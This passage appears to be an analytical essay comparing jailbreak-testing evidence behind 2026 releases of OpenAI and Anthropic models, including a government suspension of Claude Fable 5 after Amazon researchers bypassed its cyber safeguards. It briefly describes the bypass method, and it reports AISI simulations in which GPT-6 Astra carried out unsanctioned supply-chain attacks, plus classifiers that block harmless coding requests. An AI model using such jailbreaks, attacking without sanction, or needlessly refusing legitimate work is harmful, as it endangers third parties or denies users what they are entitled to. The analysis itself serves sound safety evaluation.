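The stricter safeguards interrupted some legitimate users, so OpenAI added an option in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, to retry a blocked request on a less capable model. This makes false alarms less disruptive, but the option is least useful to people who most need the stronger model.

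The tests affected the release by giving OpenAI a list of things to fix. The company says it mitigated every finding from the four private organisations before launch. But it is hard to see what test result would have stopped the release, since OpenAI treated the "sufficiently minimize" standard as met despite universal jailbreaks in every round.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at first only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was available to the public, so its safeguards had to block access to those abilities.

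The US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic said at launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

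On 12 June, three days after the release, the government issued an export control directive. It barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers.

#### The government's case

The directive cited national security authorities and required an end to foreign nationals' access to these two models. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details, and the company understood the concern to be that someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5.

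There is a stronger case for acting quickly. An official who heard about the bypass on 12 June could not have known how far the method would extend, and Anthropic itself described the model behind the safeguards as the best in the world at this kind of attack. If the method had worked on serious targets, waiting two weeks for a full analysis could have allowed irreversible damage, whereas a suspension could end as soon as the analysis was complete. There is no public evidence that officials reasoned this way, but it would have been a sensible argument.

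An export control fits that argument badly, though, because it restricts who may use a model, and an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. The directive led to a complete shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't determine its users' nationalities.

#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic complied but called the directive a misunderstanding. It said that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it saw were minor, relatively simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models for that reason would, in Anthropic's view, "essentially halt all new model deployments". It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent and fair process, set out in law and based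 on technical facts.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports a longer investigation, which found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried on the exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the method had reached only requests within its "safety margin", which are probably harmless.

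This is strong evidence that Amazon's results gave an attacker nothing new. It is weaker evidence that the method itself is no help to attackers, because a jailbreak that works on easy flaws might also work on hard ones. Testing this would mean using the method on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but the test it describes is the comparison on the flaws in Amazon's report.

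Anthropic's main result was that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak. Amazon had found a narrow one, which is consistent with that result. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether a narrow jailbreak was enough to withdraw a model, and more testing for universal jailbreaks would not have settled that.

#### The return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It also reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

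The 99% figure shows that the repair works on the technique it was designed for. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts, and the figure doesn't cover attackers who change the technique to get around the classifier. CAISI's tests are probably more important as evidence of the safeguards' general strength, but the public has only Anthropic's one-sentence summary of them.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. In its post, Anthropic doesn't say whether the classifier, CAISI's tests or these promises persuaded the government to lift the controls.

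Ordinary users lost the model for almost three weeks, and when it returned, the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had described Amazon's technique as giving access only to routine defensive work. If that description is right, Anthropic made its filters worse for legitimate programmers to block something that was not dangerous.

Anthropic doesn't say how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards passed a request to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. That figure is a rough ceiling on the share of sessions in which a harmless request was diverted, since some diverted requests must have been harmful, but it predates the new classifier. Diverted users still get an answer from Opus 4.8, so most false alarms inconvenience them less than a refusal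 would.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would work less well in biology. In a later post about Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic says that the model could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". Even a jailbreak that worked on only a few biology requests could therefore be dangerous. Anthropic also says it wants to widen access for legitimate researchers through better classifiers and programmes for trusted users.

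#### Fable 5 beside GPT-5.6

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 broadly available nine days after the government lifted the controls on Fable 5. Testers had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of AISI's testing, and none in Fable 5. From those results alone, one would have expected the government to worry more about GPT-5.6.

Some differences between the cases could justify the order of events. The institute reported its jailbreaks privately and OpenAI worked on them before launch, while Amazon's bypass affected a model that was already public. Fable 5's underlying model was also more dangerous, if Anthropic's description is right. A small flaw in the safeguards of a very capable model can matter more than a large flaw in those of a less capable one, but judging this requires assessing the models' capabilities, which attack success rates don't measure.

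### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a harder case, and it includes robustness evidence. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack on the computer running the browser. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

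On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so Sol let through almost five times as many. This comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage. According to OpenAI's system card, attacker models wrote the prompts in the company's fixed jailbreak tests to beat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on them. If the cyber set was made the same way, part of Astra's advantage is that the prompts weren't written to beat it.

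OpenAI also attacked Astra together with its production safeguards. Cyber jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark of exploit development, and neither did systematic variations on known attacks. Searches for new methods did find jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. One part of this work used about 200,000 GPU hours, compared with 700,000 for GPT-5.6. GPU hours are a poor way to compare the two efforts, because the Astra figure leaves out the computing used by the attacking models and covers only some of the searches, and OpenAI says that its attackers had become more efficient.

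Four private organisations tested Astra with grey-box access and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To count, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that the policies forbid and leave the model able to do the relevant work. A serious attacker needs that kind of jailbreak, so the result counts in Astra's favour. The testers of GPT-5.6 started with a looser rule, so Astra's apparent improvement on that model may partly reflect the stricter criteria. The section on jailbreak testing in Astra's card contains no counterpart to AISI's rounds of testing on GPT-5.6, which would have been the most useful comparison.

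In biology tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, Astra's safeguarded version failed to refuse 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 33.8% for Sol. But it blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

OpenAI relied on restricted access as well as robustness. It limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to extend them later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. In a test of writing proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. The restriction protects against some attacks that no tester has found, because the public version is trained and monitored to withhold nearly all such work, but it also denies that work to every defender outside the programme.

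Jailbreak tests were only part of the evidence OpenAI needed. At the Critical level, OpenAI also considers the danger that the model will attack someone without a user asking it to. OpenAI's own tests suggested that Astra followed restrictions much better than Sol. On 28 September, after the release, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust. The two results may come from different situations, but a low jailbreak rate could not have predicted either result, because neither set of tests involved an attacker trying to get past the safeguards.

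### What settled each case

For GPT-5.5, the measurements showed that a skilled team could break the cyber safeguards in less than a day as they stood before the last round of changes, but not that the changes fixed the problem. OpenAI released the model because it trusted its repairs and its other safeguards and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

The evidence on GPT-5.6 was clearer and less favourable. Universal jailbreaks existed, experts could find them quickly, and a jailbroken model stayed competent. OpenAI could fix the jailbreaks it knew about. The case for release depended on three things that the robustness tests did not measure: the model's limited ability to attack well-defended targets, OpenAI's confidence that it could keep up with new jailbreaks, and the expected benefit to defenders.

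Fable 5's testers had shown that universal jailbreaks were hard to find. The government suspended the model on national security grounds that it did not explain in detail, before Anthropic had finished comparing Amazon's specific findings with what attackers could already do. The completed comparison showed that those findings added little or nothing. The new classifier's 99% figure measured only whether Amazon's technique still worked. The suspension ended without settling the policy question of whether a narrow jailbreak justifies a recall.

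The tests support the claim that known attacks, and new ones of similar kinds, work much less often on Astra than on Sol. OpenAI evidently did not think this was enough to give everyone Astra's most dangerous abilities, and it limited access to them.
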